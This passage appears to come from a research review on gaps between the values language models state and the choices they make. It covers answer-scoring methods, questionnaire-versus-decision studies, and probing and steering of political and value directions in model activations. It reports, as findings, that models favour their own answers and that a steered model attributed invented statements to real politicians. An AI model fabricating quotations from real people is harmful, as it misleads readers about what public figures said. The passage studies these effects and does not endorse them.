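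A stricter test compares the values in a model's ratings with those in its free answer to the same situation, then repeats the comparison with the situations shuffled. In all 18 configurations that the researchers could test, the values were slightly more similar when the situations matched, by a median of 0.07 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. No configuration met the coverage rule, because the scorer found no value in 47% of free answers. The test therefore doesn't establish whether models express the same values in ratings and free text.

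### Five ways of scoring the same answers

Chetvergov and colleagues scored the free answers in five ways to find out how much the scorer matters. Their main method extracts the passages that express a value, and the model ValueLlama classifies each passage as supporting or opposing that value. A second method gives the same passages to a classifier, DeBERTa, which detects only whether a value is present. Two more methods skip the extraction and apply DeBERTa to the answer itself, one sentence by sentence and the other as a whole. The fifth, FULCRA, estimates all ten values at once.

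The two direct uses of DeBERTa agreed on an answer's leading value 82% of the time, but the main method agreed with the sentence-by-sentence version only 31% of the time. FULCRA found several values in 96% of answers, and the top two were usually almost tied. Universalism, concern for all people and for nature, ranked ninth of ten under the main method but first when DeBERTa was applied to the same extracted passages.

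Three people then labelled the values in 200 of the answers and agreed only moderately (κ = 0.42). The researchers compared each scorer with the majority label using the AUC, the probability that a value labelled present gets a higher score than one labelled absent (0.5 is chance). FULCRA reached 0.893, though on only 91 of the answers, DeBERTa reached 0.784 on the extracted passages, and the main method reached 0.585. This comparison puts the main method at a disadvantage, because it measures whether an answer supports or opposes a value, not just whether the value is present. Still, the correlations of 0.43 and 0.50 depend on the scorer that agreed least with the human labels, so they are weak evidence that models follow different values when they write than when they choose.

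### Models prefer their own answers

The comparison between a model's own answer and the ready-made responses doesn't need a scorer. In each comparison, a model got +1 if it chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the other response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations that met the conditions preferred their own answers on average, with averages from 0.51 to 0.93 and a median of 0.79. A model would average 0.79 if, for example, it chose its own answer in both orders in 85% of comparisons, the other response in both orders in 6%, and changed its choice with the order in 9%.

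Checking both orders was necessary because option order affected the choices of all 18 configurations that qualified for that test. They picked the first option between 39% and 66% of the time.

This is the most consistent result in the study, and a stable disposition would produce it. But a free answer, whichever model wrote it, gives reasons and can offer a compromise, as in the expense-claim example. A model might prefer any answer with those features, or any text that resembles its own writing. Pairing each model's answer with a free answer from another model would help to separate these explanations.

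Three base models also preferred their own answers, averaging 0.51 to 0.72, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for their post-trained versions. The preference therefore doesn't depend entirely on the values or manner that post-training gives an assistant.

### Questionnaires and decisions

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared answers to a questionnaire with decisions. (This is not the team that studied Claude's real conversations.) They collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice and had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 write a response to each post for each of the ten Schwartz values. They used these responses to make 15,000 four-option questions.

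In one post, a parent complains that an ex-partner is taking their three-year-old to play on a bouncy castle at his new girlfriend's house, despite an agreement to talk before introducing the child to new partners. The options include proposing a meeting to revisit the agreement and reminding the ex-partner of the family traditions they both promised to uphold.

Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, answered these questions and a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire. Their decisions were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between the value profiles of every pair of models. Their questionnaire profiles were also similar, though less so. But the questionnaire scores correlated with the decisions at only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 Americans who did both tasks.

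Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, but some of the options are also better advice than others. A model that values tradition can still reject a lecture on family traditions as a way to settle an argument about a bouncy castle. Sensible respondents with different values would avoid the same poor options, which would also explain why ten models from ten companies made nearly the same decisions and why the models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the people's.

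The questionnaire and the posts also concern different situations. Chetvergov and colleagues found a clear link between models' ratings and choices when both involved the same responses, but almost none between a general questionnaire and free answers. A low correlation between tests of different situations is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't act on what it endorses.

People's profiles varied much more than the models' did. Some of that variation is noise, because each value appeared as an option about 43 times for each person, compared with 6,000 times for most models.

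The researchers also gave every task in five wordings. The standard deviation across wordings was 9.3% of the average score for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the decisions. This difference doesn't show that a single decision is steadier than a single questionnaire answer, because averaging over thousands of decisions removes far more random variation than averaging over the questionnaire's roughly four items per value.

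### Matching each value to an action

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, matched statements and actions more closely. They combined 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values into 7,392 cases. In each case, they asked a model how far it agreed with the value, then had it choose between an action that expresses the value and one that rejects it. They averaged the results over eight wordings of each task. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B.

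They report "substantial" gaps, based on F1 scores from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match. F1 makes the gap look larger than it is because it ignores the cases where a model endorsed a value both times, and these were the majority. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a model endorses the value both times in 800, rejects it both times in 50, and switches in 150. Its statement and action match 85% of the time, but

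F1 = 2 × 50 / (2 × 50 + 150) = 0.40.

The actual mismatch rates were between 14% and 19%. GPT-4o had fewer mismatches than GPT-4o mini, although its F1 score was lower.

Some of these mismatches aren't failures to act on a value. In one case about religion in the United States, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, "rather than showing unwavering support for them in every instance". A loyal person could easily do the same. The labels also add error. Reviewers from the relevant cultures checked 90 of the actions and judged 88% to be correct, so about one in eight may not express its value properly. The size of the gap depends heavily on the scoring, as it did for the stated and revealed rankings that Mahajan and colleagues recalculated with neutral answers.

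Shen and colleagues also found that models' words and choices differed in opposite directions. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent, it had nearly always rejected a value in words and then chosen the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the reverse, endorsing a value and then choosing against it. Random errors alone wouldn't obviously produce opposite patterns in two models, so these patterns deserve more attention than the overall rate of inconsistency.

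### Reading a concept from a model's activations

Researchers who can run a model themselves can also look for values inside it. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula that tries to read a concept from them:

prediction = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ,

where the x's are activations and the θ's are weights that the researcher fits to labelled examples. The weights define a *direction*, and moving the activations along it raises the prediction.

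Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied three older models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians and recorded the activations just before it wrote the statement. They then trained probes on these activations to predict a score from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) that political scientists calculate from each politician's votes.

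A probe with many weights can fit almost any set of scores, so the researchers fitted the weights on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half. The best probes' predictions had rank correlations of about 0.85 with the real scores. Probes trained on randomly shuffled scores reached only about 0.15.

To check whether the models had simply memorised each politician's score, the researchers asked them for statements by 400 news outlets and applied the same probes without retraining. The probes' predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' political slant. That is hard to explain unless the models represent something general about American politics.

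Testing a probe on a different kind of material can reveal that it learned the wrong thing. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how earlier probes for truth failed on sentences containing a negation, which suggests they had learned a feature that merely accompanied truth in the training examples. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues also warn that a single left–right direction can mix several political concepts, much as a Political Compass coordinate does.

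### Changing the activations

To find out whether a direction affects what a model writes, a researcher can add it to the activations while the model is writing. This is called *steering*. Kim and colleagues used

new activations = x + α · σ · θ,

where σ is the activations' usual spread and α sets the strength and direction of the push. When they wrote about nine issues such as abortion and gun control, all three models sounded more conservative as α rose. The correlation between α and the slant of the text was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two.

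Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, repeated the approach on Llama 3.1 8B with 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The model named the party of a tweet's author correctly 64.4% of the time, while a probe on its activations had an AUC of 0.945. Accuracy and AUC are different scales, but the probe's scores for the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart, so one cut-off would sort about 83% of the tweets correctly if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The activations thus contain more information about party than the model's answers do, although the probe had the advantage of training on labelled tweets.

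Tam then had the model complete 150 political sentences. It wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable" when Tam pushed it left, and called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" when he pushed it right. It also attributed invented statements to real politicians. Pushing the model didn't always change its stance, since it opposed repealing Obamacare either way.

She also removed the direction, which tests whether the model needs it. Some completions became neutral, but the one about Medicare for All still sounded conservative and the one about Obamacare still leaned left. Either the direction captures only part of the model's political representation, or other parts of the network restore what she removed.

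### Why a decodable value may not guide behaviour

A model has to represent a speaker's politics to continue the speaker's text. Kim and colleagues trained their probes on the views of politicians whom the models were imitating, so the probes show that the models can represent conservatism, not that they hold conservative views. A probe can also detect a role that a model has been assigned. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) told models to adopt liberal or conservative personas and found that representations consistent with the persona formed in the second half of the layers.

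Steering is stronger evidence, but it can also mislead, because a large enough push can make a model say things it would never have said otherwise. To show that a model ordinarily uses a value, a researcher also has to weaken the value's direction and see whether the relevant choices change.

The best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for changing it. For example, a model might have one activation that rises when a text is conservative but also varies with sentence length, and a second that varies only with sentence length. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the effect of length and gives a perfect measure of the text's politics. But pushing the activations along that direction also changes the second one, which is unrelated to politics.

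Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, comparing directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. The best directions for probing and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result may not carry over to values. Steering along a probe direction often still has some effect. In *Don't Ask* (2026), stronger pushes along a probe direction moved answers further towards the intended concept in 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept.

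*BACH-V* (2026) found that probes trained to recognise particular values worked on abstract definitions, concrete events and decisions, but steering hardly changed the abstract value concepts. A model can therefore represent a value clearly in a form that this kind of steering hardly changes.

Chetvergov and colleagues trained probes on activations from just before a model answered and on activations from the answer itself, to see when the information appears. For post-trained models, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.81 with the earlier activations and 0.87 with the later ones. For choices between ready-made responses, accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, where guessing gives 50%. The later activations contain the answer, so a probe can read it from them, as expected, and only the earlier ones could show a preference at work before the model answers.

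In those earlier results, probes for ratings carried over well from some collections of situations to others, but probes for choices did worse than ones trained on shuffled answers. The models' choices followed their ratings in every collection, so the problem may be with the probes rather than the models' preferences.

The closest evidence about a model's own preferences comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). While a model chose between two tasks, the researchers added a "preference" direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. This changed the model's choices when they combined the results from both task orders, and it worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Here too, steering worked best at an earlier layer (23) than the one where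 the probe generalised best (32). A direction inside a model can therefore control which task it picks, but a preference between tasks may reflect difficulty or familiarity as well as values.
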